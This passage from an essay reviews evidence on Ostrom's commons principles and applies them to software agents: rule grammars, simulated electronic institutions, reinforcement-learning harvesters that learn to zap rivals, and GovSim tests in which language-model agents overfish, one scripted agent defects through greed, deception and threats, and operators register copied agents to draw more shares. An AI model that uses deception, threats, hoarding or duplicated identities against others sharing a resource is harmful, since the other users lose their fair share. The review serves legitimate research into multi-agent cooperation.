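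Eleven components can be combined in 2,048 ways, and no study has more than a few dozen complete cases. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the general finding that communities need many principles at once than for any particular combination.

### Objections to the field evidence

Ostrom can be criticized for choosing cases because they had lasted, although she also compared them with failures, and the later reviews include many more failures (30 of the 63 cases in the first row of the table). Two subtler biases are harder to remove. Researchers may never study a community whose rules collapsed within a few years, and an author who admires Ostrom may look harder for her principles in a thriving village. The 2010 review provides some evidence against the second bias. Its 31 studies that never mentioned the principles scored 3.97 on average, slightly higher than the 3.60 average for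 the 60 studies that set out to evaluate them.

A better answer is to do new fieldwork and ask the same questions at every site. For *Social-Ecological Institutional Fit in Volunteer-Based Organizations* (2021), Whittaker, Crippen and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 31 lake organisations in one Wisconsin county. They found that different combinations of principles and local conditions led to the same results. But first-hand data can also come from a skewed sample. The Indian non-profit chose villages where it was already working, which probably explains why nearly three-quarters of them were highly successful.

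A second difficulty is that success may lead a community to adopt the principles, rather than result from them. A village with a healthy forest can afford guards and has more reason to hold meetings about it. Failure can also lead a village to adopt them. Cox and colleagues describe a study by Agrawal and Chhatre of 95 community forests in India, where the forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once their forest was in trouble. That correlation doesn't show that guards damage forests. A positive correlation wouldn't show that guards help, either, since mutual trust could lead a village both to protect its forest and to set up good institutions. Field trials of monitoring and laboratory experiments can separate these possibilities, because the researchers decide which groups get the institution.

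Other critics think the principles neglect power. "The community" may be a few large landowners, and a village assembly that is formally open to everyone may only approve what they want. Törbel's winter rule kept the pasture productive, but it gave the most grazing to whoever owned the most meadow and left newcomers with none. In some of the Japanese villages that Ostrom studied, only some households had political rights. A resource can last for centuries under arrangements like these, so its survival is poor evidence that they were fair. The more recent studies partly address this objection by including conflict, trust or equity in their measures of success. The Indian study, however, set a low standard for equity, counting a village as equitable unless it had both members who were consistently disadvantaged and members who had been cut off from benefits.

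The principles are largely untested beyond small groups. Cox and colleagues say they cannot answer this objection from their data because they did not analyse large systems, but they think it plausible that proportional benefits, conflict resolution, participation and nested layers would still matter. In San Bernardino County, California, groundwater pumpers went to court and created a special district, as users of nearby basins had successfully done, but these arrangements worked less well for a whole region than for a single basin. *Governing the Global Fisheries Commons* (Paniagua and Rayamajhee, 2023) proposes treating the world's fisheries as a nested set of connected problems instead of one commons. This framework is a sensible way to apply the eighth principle, but it does not test the principle.

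Outside shocks can also undo a sound local institution. A study of 48 Indian irrigation communities found less cooperation where farmers had closer links to towns and markets, and reefs in Papua New Guinea were more likely to be overfished near a market. One explanation is that people with other income depend less on the resource, so they have less to lose if it fails. The principles barely cover prices, roads or city jobs. Cox and colleagues accept this gap and recommend reading the principles as conditions that make success more likely.

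Ostrom warned against panaceas, meaning single solutions that officials apply everywhere. Copying her list into a regulation would be this kind of mistake, and would probably break the principle that rules should fit local conditions. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated sanctions in their formal rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Sri Lanka's government repeatedly reorganised its large irrigation systems from above without winning the farmers' cooperation. An experimental project then organised farmers from the bottom up, without a blueprint, and turned one large system around.

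### Groups of other kinds

In *Generalizing the Core Design Principles for the Efficacy of Groups* (2013), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Michael Cox extended the principles well beyond natural resources. They argued that almost any group whose members must cooperate to reach a shared goal faces the same basic problem. Members who contribute less can do better than their colleagues, even though the whole group suffers. One of their examples is a programme in Binghamton, New York, that used the principles to design a school for teenagers who were failing their courses. Its students did much better than a comparison group, but the programme also changed how they were taught, so the result can't show how much the principles contributed.

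Their theoretical argument relies on multilevel selection, the idea that evolution can act on groups as well as individuals. Suppose one group has eight restrained members and two greedy ones, and another has two restrained and eight greedy. In the first group, each restrained member gains 5 imitators and each greedy member gains 6. In the second, which has damaged its resource, each restrained member gains only 1 and each greedy member only 2. If the imitators replace the original members, the restrained share falls from 80% to 77% in the first group and from 20% to 11% in the second. But the share across both groups rises from 50% to 60%, because the first group grows much more.

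Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, sets out the Price equation, which separates the two effects:

average success × change in average restraint = selection between groups + selection within groups

In the example, selection between groups contributes +0.51 and selection within groups contributes −0.16. Dividing their sum, 0.35, by the average of 3.5 imitators per member gives the rise of 0.10. Monitoring and sanctions make greed less profitable inside a group, which brings the negative term closer to zero. On this view, the principles should help wherever individual gain conflicts with the group's success, including in groups that don't share a pasture.

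Harré extends the equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents, with separate terms for each, and treats Ostrom's principles as ways to align their interests with the firm's. The proposal is theoretical. It also depends on selection between groups, which can favour good institutions only if groups differ and the more successful ones spread. Swiss villages met these conditions without planning to, and had centuries to try out different rules. But a thousand firms running the same AI model with the same default settings would offer very little variety to select from.

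## The principles written as rules for software agents

Researchers can use a simulation to introduce one of Ostrom's principles into a hundred identical villages and count how many keep their pasture, which is impossible with real villages. Computer scientists were running such experiments by 2012, years before language-model agents came into use. Their programs could not interpret a rule in ordinary language as a villager can, so a programmer had to specify whom each rule applied to, what it required, and what happened when an agent broke it.

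### A grammar of rules

Ostrom had already worked on a similar problem for human institutions. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Sue Crawford and Ostrom set out a syntax for the statements that make up an institution. A full rule has five components, as in this invented rule for a lagoon fishery: "Members of the cooperative must not set nets in the lagoon during the spawning season, or else they lose their fishing rights for a month."

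| Component | Question it answers | In the fishing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who? | Members of the cooperative |
| Deontic | May, must or must not? | Must not |
| Aim | Do what? | Set nets |
| Conditions | When and where? | In the lagoon, during the spawning season |
| Or else | What follows a breach? | Loss of fishing rights for a month |

Without the penalty, the statement is a norm. Members must not set nets, but there is no set consequence if they do. If "must not" also becomes "do not", the statement is a shared strategy, "members do not set nets in the lagoon during the spawning season". They may stay away only because the catch sells badly then, and a better price would bring them back.

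These differences matter for software because a person may obey a norm out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but a program has neither unless somebody builds it in. The penalty also needs its own rules, which must assign someone to inspect the lagoon and give someone the authority to suspend a member's rights.

### Powers and permissions

A parsed rule is a fixed sentence, but members' rights change as they join, vote, overfish and serve out penalties. In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (2012), Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis used a notation that tracks these changes. They had in mind sensor networks, cloud computing and electricity grids, where agents with different goals share limited resources without a central controller, and decisions come too fast for a human operator. They expected agents to make mistakes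 and to cheat, so they cared more about making the arrangement last than about dividing the resource optimally each time.

The rules are written in the Event Calculus, a logic in which events make facts start or stop being true. If a gatekeeper admits an agent at time 3, the fact "this agent is a member" holds from then until a later event, such as an expulsion, ends it. From a list of events and their times, a computer can work out every agent's status at any moment.

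Pitt and colleagues distinguished between what an agent can physically do, what it has the power to do, and what it has permission to do. Power here means the ability to change someone's official status. For example, a registrar can marry two people by pronouncing them married, but a guest who says the same words can't. Under one of the expulsion methods, the gatekeeper has the power to expel any member at any time, but has permission only once that member's penalties reach a set level. An expulsion without permission would take effect but break the rules.

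A request for resources becomes a valid claim in the same way. An agent has the power to make a valid request if it is a member, has not already made a request in the current round, and is not under a penalty. The system ignores requests from any other agent. A valid request obliges another agent, the head of the institution, to allocate resources by whatever method is in force. In a queue, the agent at the front gets what it asked for. Under rationing, an agent that asks for 60 when the ration is 40 gets 40.

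The agent can still take 60, because the rules do not physically prevent it. If a monitor reports this, the agent's offence count rises to 1 and the head gains the power to impose a first penalty, which removes the agent's power to make requests. When the head later lifts the penalty, the agent regains that power, but the offence stays on record, so the next one brings a heavier penalty. The agent can also appeal, and if the head accepts, the penalty and the offence count each fall by one.

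Members can change some of these rules by voting. Ostrom distinguished operational rules for daily use, collective-choice rules for changing those, and constitutional rules on who may decide. In the 2012 system, queueing and rationing are operational rules, and members choose between them under a collective-choice rule. When the head closes a ballot, it is obliged to declare the result the votes support, and its declaration puts the winning method into force. Pitt and colleagues wrote no constitutional rules and instead fixed in advance who the head was and how some of the votes worked.

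They encoded the first six principles in this way. The seventh, outside recognition of the right to organise, held automatically because the simulation contained no outside authority. They left the eighth, nested layers, for later work.

### How long the institutions lasted

The simulation had 120 agents, of which 100 began as members. The shared pool held at most 10,000 units, and its refill rate changed every 50 steps. Under the queue, a member asked for 50 units on average in nine steps out of ten, or about 4,500 units a step for the whole group, but in lean periods the pool regained no more than 3,500. An institution ended when its pool was empty or it had no members left, and otherwise ran for 500 steps. Pitt and colleagues ran each combination of principles 100 times, always with half of the outsiders willing to steal.

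| Members' behaviour | Principles switched on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All obey | Strictly policed boundaries | All ended at about step 140 |
| All obey | Loosely policed boundaries, allocation rules | All ended at about step 140 |
| All obey | Strictly policed boundaries, allocation rules | A fifth lasted more than twice as long |
| All obey | The same, plus voting | All lasted to the end |
| Half overuse, and some err | Boundaries, allocation rules, voting | Four-fifths ended before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 |
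| Half overuse, and some err | The same, plus monitoring, with expulsion for a first offence | Very few ended, but far more than 50 agents were out |
| Half overuse, and some err | The same, but with graduated sanctions | None ended |
| Half overuse, and some err | The same, plus appeals | Very few ended, and more members remained |

The advantage of voting, which appears to strongly support Ostrom's third principle, may have come entirely from more frequent decisions. Members voted at every step, typically for the queue when the pool was more than three-quarters full and for rationing otherwise. In the runs without voting, an outside party chose the method by the same process but only once every 50 steps. An outside party that checked the pool at every step might have done just as well. Participation could not have its other possible benefits, such as local knowledge or greater willingness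 to obey, because the agents had no way to express either.

The result for graduated sanctions also depends on how the agents were programmed to respond to penalties. Suspensions lasted five steps for a first offence, ten for a second and fifteen for a third, and an agent could become more compliant when it returned. Expulsion for a first offence gave members no such chance, and it also removed many who had taken too much by accident. If penalties had not changed behaviour, suspension would only have delayed the cheats. Whether penalties change the behaviour of other agents would have to be tested.

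Appeals helped honest members but let some cheats off. The head accepted an appeal if nobody had reported the agent in the previous 30 steps, so a deliberate cheat caught for the first time was treated the same as a member who had made a mistake.

Pitt and colleagues also varied the amount of monitoring, which used up part of the resource. Each check of a member used 50 units, so checking a tenth of the members at every step used about 500 units, as much as ten average requests. When all members obeyed, this much monitoring emptied the pool in every run before step 150, although every institution survived without monitoring its members. When half of the members deliberately overused the pool, every unmonitored institution ended before step 160. All the institutions that checked only 1% of members had failed by step 410, but 70 of the 100 that checked 10% survived.

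Pitt and colleagues concluded that the six principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions, but their results support a narrower claim. With obedient members, three principles were enough, and adding a fourth could be fatal if the institution put too many resources into it. This fits Ostrom's second principle, that rules should suit local conditions, better than it fits a universal checklist. They accept that no single setting suits every population, and suggest that an institution would need some way to learn what its members are like.

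### Agents that learned to exclude rivals

Researchers can also give agents no rules and let them learn. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed agents on a grid where they collected apples. The chance that a picked apple would grow back at each step depended on how many other apples remained nearby. It was 10% with more than four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch picked bare did not recover until the game reset.

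The agents used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Each agent saw only part of the grid and estimated how many apples each possible action would eventually bring it. It usually chose the action with the highest estimate, then corrected that estimate based on what happened. No agent got a reward for the others' apples. One action fired a beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. Firing the beam earned nothing directly and took time the agent could have spent picking apples.

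A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups on a larger map went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 games, the agents were clumsy, so apples stayed plentiful. In the second, they became good at finding apples and stripped the map by about halfway through each game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

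The recovery began after about 1,500 games, when the agents learned to use the beam on rivals. At first they did this when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. With more agents out of action, the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. In a version without the beam, harvesting remained much less sustainable.

Unlike Ostrom's sanctions, use of the beam did not depend on what the target had done. Agents had as much reason to hit a careful harvester as one that stripped a patch bare, if it stood near apples they wanted. This was closer to Hardin's remedy of private property, which these agents enforced by violence. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent took over a small territory, kept others out and harvested it sustainably. It collected more apples than the other eleven,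 who generally depleted the rest of the map.

Exclusion also produced inequality. On maps where walls left each region with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. If one region was also richer than the others, that agent's rivals never caught up. The incentives also led to too much fighting. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam whatever the others did, just as a herder on Hardin's pasture does better by adding a cow, but the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents did not use it.

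Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may sometimes sustain a commons without the bargaining and appeals that people use. I think their results offer only limited reassurance, because every game began with a fresh stock of apples. The agents could ruin the map hundreds of times before they learned to do better, but a real fishery may not recover from its first collapse.

### Built-in assumptions and later work

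The agents in both systems had fixed goals. The 2017 agents were meant to get apples, while the 2012 agents were programmed with a tendency to obey the rules or overuse the resource. At most half of the 2012 members took more than their share, by up to 20%. No agent in either system looked for loopholes, bribed the monitor or organised a faction before a vote.

The monitor in the 2012 institution inspected only some agents, but it measured exactly how much each of those had taken and always reported it truthfully. The head never favoured a friend or refused to enforce a penalty. Outsiders caught stealing disappeared from the simulation, and an expelled member could never rejoin. These assumptions remove most of the difficulty from monitoring, sanctions and dispute settlement, the parts of an institution that people find hardest to keep honest. The simulation is better evidence that the principles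 can work together as a set of procedures than that they would withstand agents determined to defeat them.

Later work also treats the principles as procedures. In *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of lecture slides, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) match each of the first six principles to an existing computing technique. Boundaries become access control, for example, and collective choice becomes a voting protocol. They also warn about rules that can change themselves. In their short example program, one rule deletes a fact that another relies on, so the answer to the same question is "true" or "false" depending on which rule the computer tries first. The legal philosopher Peter Suber argued that any system with unlimited power to amend its own rules will end in this kind of paradox. The 2012 system avoided the problem by keeping its highest rules fixed, but this also meant its members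 could never replace a bad head.

Pitt and Mertzani also consider moving from one institution to many an unsolved problem. Their example is rice farming in Bali, where water shortages give neighbouring groups a reason to plant at different times, while pests give them a reason to plant at the same time. Water temples coordinate planting at a level between the single group and the whole catchment. A program's ability to govern one pool well does not enable it to determine where that middle level should be.

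Other researchers have used Ostrom's ideas to predict the effects of a rule before anyone adopts it. *Enabling Game-Theoretical Analysis of Social Rules* (Montes, 2021) describes a language with separate types of rule for who may take part, which roles they have, what each role may do, and what follows from their actions. Changing a rule changes the agents' incentives, which game theory can then analyse if it is known what the agents want.

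*Institutional AI* also applies the 1995 grammar to language-model agents, proposing to govern them by public rules and penalties. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (Osmond 2026) explains that the proposal relies entirely on the penalties, the grammar's "or else", because nobody can assume that such agents have internalized a norm. Programmers could set how much weight the agents of 2012 gave to the rules, but with a language model they have to find this out by experiment.

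## How language-model agents use a shared resource without institutions

Many of these experiments use GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* to test whether language-model agents can sustain a shared resource when nobody tells them how much to take.

### The rules of GovSim

In the main version, five agents running on the same language model fish in a lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, which is the most it can hold. Each month has four steps:

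1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the simulation carries out all five decisions at once.
2. The simulation announces how much each agent caught.
3. The agents talk freely in ordinary language.
4. The fish left in the lake double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and to factories that pollute a river.

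The sustainable yield follows from the doubling. If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x*, the remaining *h* − *x* tons grow to 2(*h* − *x*), which is at least *h* as long as *x* is no more than *h*/2. From a full lake, the group can therefore catch 50 tons every month, or 10 per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double back to 100. If they do this all year, each agent ends with 120 tons.

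If each agent tries to catch 12 tons instead, the lake is empty in the third month:

| Month | Stock at start | Total catch | Left in the lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent has then caught 32 tons in total, about a quarter of what it could have had.

The agents fishing the lake still face the incentive Hardin described. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons in the first month while the other four catch 10 each. The stock grows back to only 80 tons, and to refill the lake the group must leave 50 tons the next month, so it can catch only 30 instead of 50. If all five share that 20-ton cut equally, the greedy agent loses 4 tons but keeps the extra 10 it caught, so it comes out 6 ahead. But an agent that took all 60 tons the others left in the first month would give up the 120 it could have caught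 over the year. Even a selfish agent therefore has reason to preserve the fish stock, though it also has reason to take somewhat more than its share.

The agents may agree on a limit, but they cannot fine or expel anyone who breaks it. In other respects, cooperation is easier in GovSim than on Hardin's pasture. No newcomers arrive in the standard version, and everyone learns exactly what everyone else caught, without any effort. The simulation provides clear boundaries and perfect monitoring, whereas Ostrom's villagers had to set their own boundaries and do their own monitoring.

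### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five in each version. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in eight runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in seven, GPT-4-turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other eight models in the main results, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never did. Four of these eight depleted the resource in the first month of every run, with an average catch of exactly 20 units per agent, which is the whole stock divided among five agents.

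These first-month failures are partly due to agents harvesting before they first talk. Discussion clearly mattered to the better models. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs, overuse rose by 21% or 22% (they give both figures). When the agents could talk, they usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. About 54% of their messages were negotiation, 45% were information, and only 1% fell into a category that covered both excuses and punishment.

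In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of the earlier months. The group survived in five of 15 runs, compared with eight in the standard version. A difference of three runs could easily be chance, but the average catch also fell from 66 units to 35, and catches became much less equal. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

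Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to poor foresight. When models chose a harvest alone, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Models that could work out the sustainable limit from their own beliefs about what others would do survived longer in the simulation. This correlation is weak evidence that poor foresight caused the failures, since more capable models tend to do better on both measures.

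In a more direct test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This is an example of what moral philosophers call universalization, or asking "what if everybody did that?" Survival time rose by four months on average. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the agents had less to calculate themselves.

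### Replications

In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) found that some small recent models also sustain the resource. In earlier tests, only the largest models of 2024 had succeeded. The best of the small models was a version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on the output of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They also confirmed that the universalization sentence helps, but traced most of the benefit to the number in it. Prompts with explicit figures consistently worked better than abstract ethical ones.

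*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, survived every time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and all the smaller open models tested failed every time, within about two months. The perfect scores can't be compared directly with the much lower 2024 rates, which also included the pasture and the river, which Piatti and colleagues had found harder. Three runs are also very few, since a model that survives half the time would survive all three one time in eight.

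Agents can also survive while underusing the lake. GPT-4o survived but fished so little that its average catch was only 71 tons out of a possible 120. With the universalization sentence, it caught 116 tons. The same sentence took GPT-4o-mini from collapse in the first month to a perfect score.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models within a group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock survived in a third of the runs, and with three or four, it survived in none. In one exchange, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to a limit of 10 tons proposed by a DeepSeek-V3 agent. Such persuasion works only if enough fish remain after the first harvest. The majority model's success on its own also doesn't guarantee that a mixed group will last, since four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini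 agent lasted less than four months on average.

Wording affected survival more than the choice between many of the models did. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fishery but changed the setting to a shared house, where the agents had to remove trash before it made the house unlivable. Of the 11 models they tested in both versions, three survived every run of the fishery and eight survived every run of the trash version. The researchers suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation may be that a model that picks a large number with little reasoning empties the lake but cleans the house. Translating the fishing instructions into Japanese changed survival very little.

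### One agent that will not cooperate

In the 2024 newcomer test, the greedy agent could change its strategy. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *The Subtle Art of Defection* by making one of four agents in GovSim follow a plan that a separate model had written in advance and revised every month. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour: greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first to set the terms, and panic buying. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 months and, in brackets, the average number of months survived.

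| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% (12.0) | 20% (6.0) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% (12.0) | 0% (5.2) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% (10.0) | 0% (3.5) |
| Mistral Large | 33% (6.7) | 20% (4.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% (8.0) | 0% (2.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 0% (1.0) | 0% (1.0) |

According to the paper's summary, cooperative groups had a perfect survival rate, but this was true only of the two GPT models. Their drop in survival with a greedy agent is still striking, and arithmetic explains much of it. With four agents, the fair share is 12.5 tons each. If one takes 25 and the others keep to 12.5, the stock falls to 75 in the second month and 25 in the third, when the greedy agent alone can take all that is left. The other three can save the lake only by taking about 8 tons each, a third of the greedy agent's catch, because GovSim gives them no way to exclude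 or fine anyone.

Greedy and first-mover strategies destroyed the resource fastest, and deceptive ones took longer. Punishment did the least damage because it began only after another agent had taken too much. In one sample plan, the punishing agent warned that if anyone took more than 8 tons, it would take 40 tons every month from then on. This penalty never ends and falls on the innocent as well as the guilty, so it is almost the opposite of Ostrom's graduated sanctions. Agents can also be unforgiving without such a script. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) cites experiments by Akata and colleagues with repeated two-choice games, in which agents often stopped cooperating permanently after a single betrayal.

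The experiment measures how much harm a committed defector can do, but not how often one would appear. One might appear in a real group if a user instructs an agent to put that user's interests first.

### Hundreds of agents

Large numbers of programs have already damaged shared resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of programs that collect training data for language models. These programs competed to download from small code-hosting sites and accidentally took some of them offline.

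Willis and colleagues asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short computer program, because asking a model for every decision of every agent would be too expensive at this scale. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all with low reasoning effort. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for one that served the agent itself. Each model produced 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games.

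In the common-pool game, each agent chooses between restrained and intensive harvesting, and intensive harvesting takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, the group takes half of a full stock and the rest grows back. If everyone harvests intensively, the stock is gone in one round. Each game lasts 20 rounds. The agents cannot communicate, and they learn only how many of the others harvested with restraint in the previous round.

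Willis and colleagues scored each group's total earnings from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best). Groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's group-serving strategies did well at every size up to 256. Gemini's group-serving strategies did well in groups of four but scored only about 50% in groups of 64.

The researchers then ran 100 simulations, over 2,000 generations, of 512 users who could see how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. When the agents played in groups of four, 56% of users ended with group-serving strategies and earnings reached 91%. In groups of 64, those figures were 19% and 15%. The other two games, in which agents contribute to a public good or to preventing a disaster, also ended worse in the larger groups.

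Two mechanisms probably contribute to this. First, as on Hardin's pasture, the temptation to take more grows with the number of users. Second, small groups differ more from one another. If half of all users choose group-serving strategies, one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of such users, while a random group of 64 almost never will. Other users can then copy the strategies of these successful small groups, which is the multilevel selection that Wilson, Ostrom and Cox relied on.

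Larger groups carried more risk in all the settings, which is a reason for caution about scale. The results are not a forecast, however, because the amount of cooperation depended on how strongly users favoured the higher earner. The agents could not talk, so the experiment does not show whether discussion, which helped five agents in GovSim, would also help 64.

### Whether stronger reasoning helps

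Better reasoning generally helps agents sustain the fishery, as would be expected if poor foresight causes its collapse. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, tested Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents sustained a common pool better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

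In other games, by contrast, reasoning models have cooperated less than ordinary ones. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports this result for models from five families in games about giving, cooperating and punishing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports that in a game where agents could choose to have sanctions, free-riding was below 1% among ordinary models but widespread among reasoning models.

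The payoffs explain much of this disagreement, because the same skill at working out consequences favours free-riding in a public goods game and restraint in the lake game. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all the players. With four players and a multiplier of 2, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to the player who makes it, so a model that works this out and plays for a high score will keep its money. In the lake game, a model that works out the consequences has a reason to hold back, because emptying the lake would end its own income.

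Some of these games also last only one round, so players have no later rounds to consider. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because *Corrupted by Reasoning* used repeated play. In a standard public goods game, players receive new money every round, however selfish they were in the last one. Free-riding makes everyone poorer but doesn't destroy the source of income, whereas overfishing can wipe out the fish stock in a month.

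The games also test different weaknesses. Many agents failed in the fishery because they did not work out the sustainable limit, a kind of mistake that reasoning corrects, whereas a public goods game has no hidden limit to find. But a model that can work out the limit can also work out that catching an extra 10 tons leaves it 6 tons better off, or that it gains nothing by leaving fish in the lake in the final month. High survival rates among reasoning models therefore do not guarantee restraint when a model could gain by cheating. A fairer comparison would run the same models with and without reasoning in both games, and vary whether they know when the game will end.

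### Limits of the simulations

Most GovSim groups are still small. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses three or five agents and runs each condition five times. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out that every agent in the standard version has the same role and the same right to fish. The standard version therefore has no equivalent of a large landowner or a farmer at the far end of a canal. The original agents also cannot change the rules, although *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies agents that govern a GovSim commons through their own executable rules.

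The models may also recognise the test. Hardin's pasture is one of the most famous examples in social science, and Piatti and colleagues published GovSim's code and prompts in 2024. A newer model that limits itself to 10 tons a month may have worked out the sustainable catch, or it may have seen the answer in its training data. Researchers could check by changing the growth rate. If the remaining fish grew by half each month instead of doubling, a full lake would sustain a total catch of only 33 tons a month, and five agents that took 10 tons each would deplete it.

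A villager who ruins a fishery may go hungry, but a language model doesn't depend on its simulated catch, which is only a number in its instructions. Its restraint may therefore reflect how it interprets the scenario more than how it would act under pressure. An experiment in which agents competed for the processor time they needed to finish real jobs would put them in a position closer to that of Ostrom's farmers.

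## Who may use the resource: membership, identity and copied agents

The agents in GovSim cannot change their names or bring in copies of themselves. Outside a simulation, somebody has to control who joins and under what name. Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, covers this.

A boundary determines who benefits when users hold back. Suppose ten boats each leave 100 pounds of small lobsters in the water, and a year later the lobsters weigh one and a half times as much. If nobody else fishes there, the ten boats get back 1,500 pounds for the 1,000 they gave up. If ten outside boats arrive and catch as much as the locals, the locals get back only 750 pounds and would have done better to take the small lobsters at once. Holding back benefits the group only if the growth factor, multiplied by the group's share of the later catch, is more than 1. With a growth factor of 1.5, the share must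 exceed two-thirds, so the ten boats gain only if no more than four such outside boats arrive.

Ostrom's *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* adds that clear membership helps build trust, because people who limit their own harvest then know whom they are cooperating with. They don't want to be a "sucker" who leaves resources for strangers to take. Marking a boundary on a map may not be enough to give them this knowledge. Many maps show the boundaries of Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, but in one farming community in its buffer zone, almost 80% of the farmers surveyed knew nothing about the reserve or where it began.

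### The lobster fishers of Maine

Lobster fishers in Maine, in the north-eastern United States, drew their own boundaries. The state requires a licence to set traps, but a fisher also needs acceptance by a harbour gang. Waring and Acheson (2017), in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, describe these gangs as groups of about eight to 50 boats, each defending an unofficial territory that is typically smaller than 100 square miles. Members warn intruders off or destroy their traps, which is illegal and often provokes retaliation. The system suits lobster fishing because a mature lobster ranges only about 32 kilometres a year, so a gang can expect to catch many of the lobsters it leaves in the water later on.

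Mainland gangs defend the water near their harbour fiercely and care less about the water further out, while island gangs defend their whole perimeter. In the 1970s, after the state legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a trap limit, four islands that already had defended perimeters set their own limits. One of them, Swan's Island, later won legal protection for its territory along with a limit of 475 traps per fisher, which cut costs and raised incomes.

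The islanders secured their boundary against outsiders before they limited their own use, as we would expect from the arithmetic. But their communities were also small and close-knit, which probably made both steps easier.

Members of a group that excludes outsiders are still tempted to overuse the resource, as Hardin described. Maine's lobster gangs had held territories for decades, but in the 1950s members of most gangs began competing to set more traps. Each trap then caught fewer lobsters, and the fishermen had more work and more tangled lines.

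Maine's total lobster catch rose from an average of 23.8 million pounds a year between the 1950s and the 1980s to 132.5 million in 2016. Acheson and Acheson (2020), in *What Does the Future Hold for Maine's Lobster Industry?*, credit the fishers' rules with only part of this increase. Warmer water helped young lobsters survive, and overfishing had removed many of the cod and haddock that eat them.

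The gangs make it hard for outsiders to join. A newcomer has the best chance if he comes from a local family and started as a teenager with a few traps, and some island gangs require that his family own land on the island. A 1995 state law formalized part of this system by creating seven zones with elected councils, an apprenticeship for new fishers, and tags that identify the owner of every trap. The zones have since set limits of 600 or 800 traps per fisher. Limiting traps per person makes sense because a fisher can buy more traps but can't easily acquire a second identity.

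### Copied, renamed and replaced agents

An AI agent is more like a fisher's trap than a fisher, because its operator (the person or firm that runs it) can start a copy in seconds, rename it, or delete it and start a replacement with a clean record. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* warns that this weakens the incentive to protect a reputation and makes obligations harder to enforce.

Suppose an institution divides 50 units a month equally among its registered agents. Five operators have one agent each, so each draws 10. If one operator registers five copies of its agent, it holds six of the ten places and draws 30, while the other four operators fall from 10 each to 5. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when someone uses many identities to gain influence, but this operator may intend no harm and may just be running a separate agent for each of six jobs.

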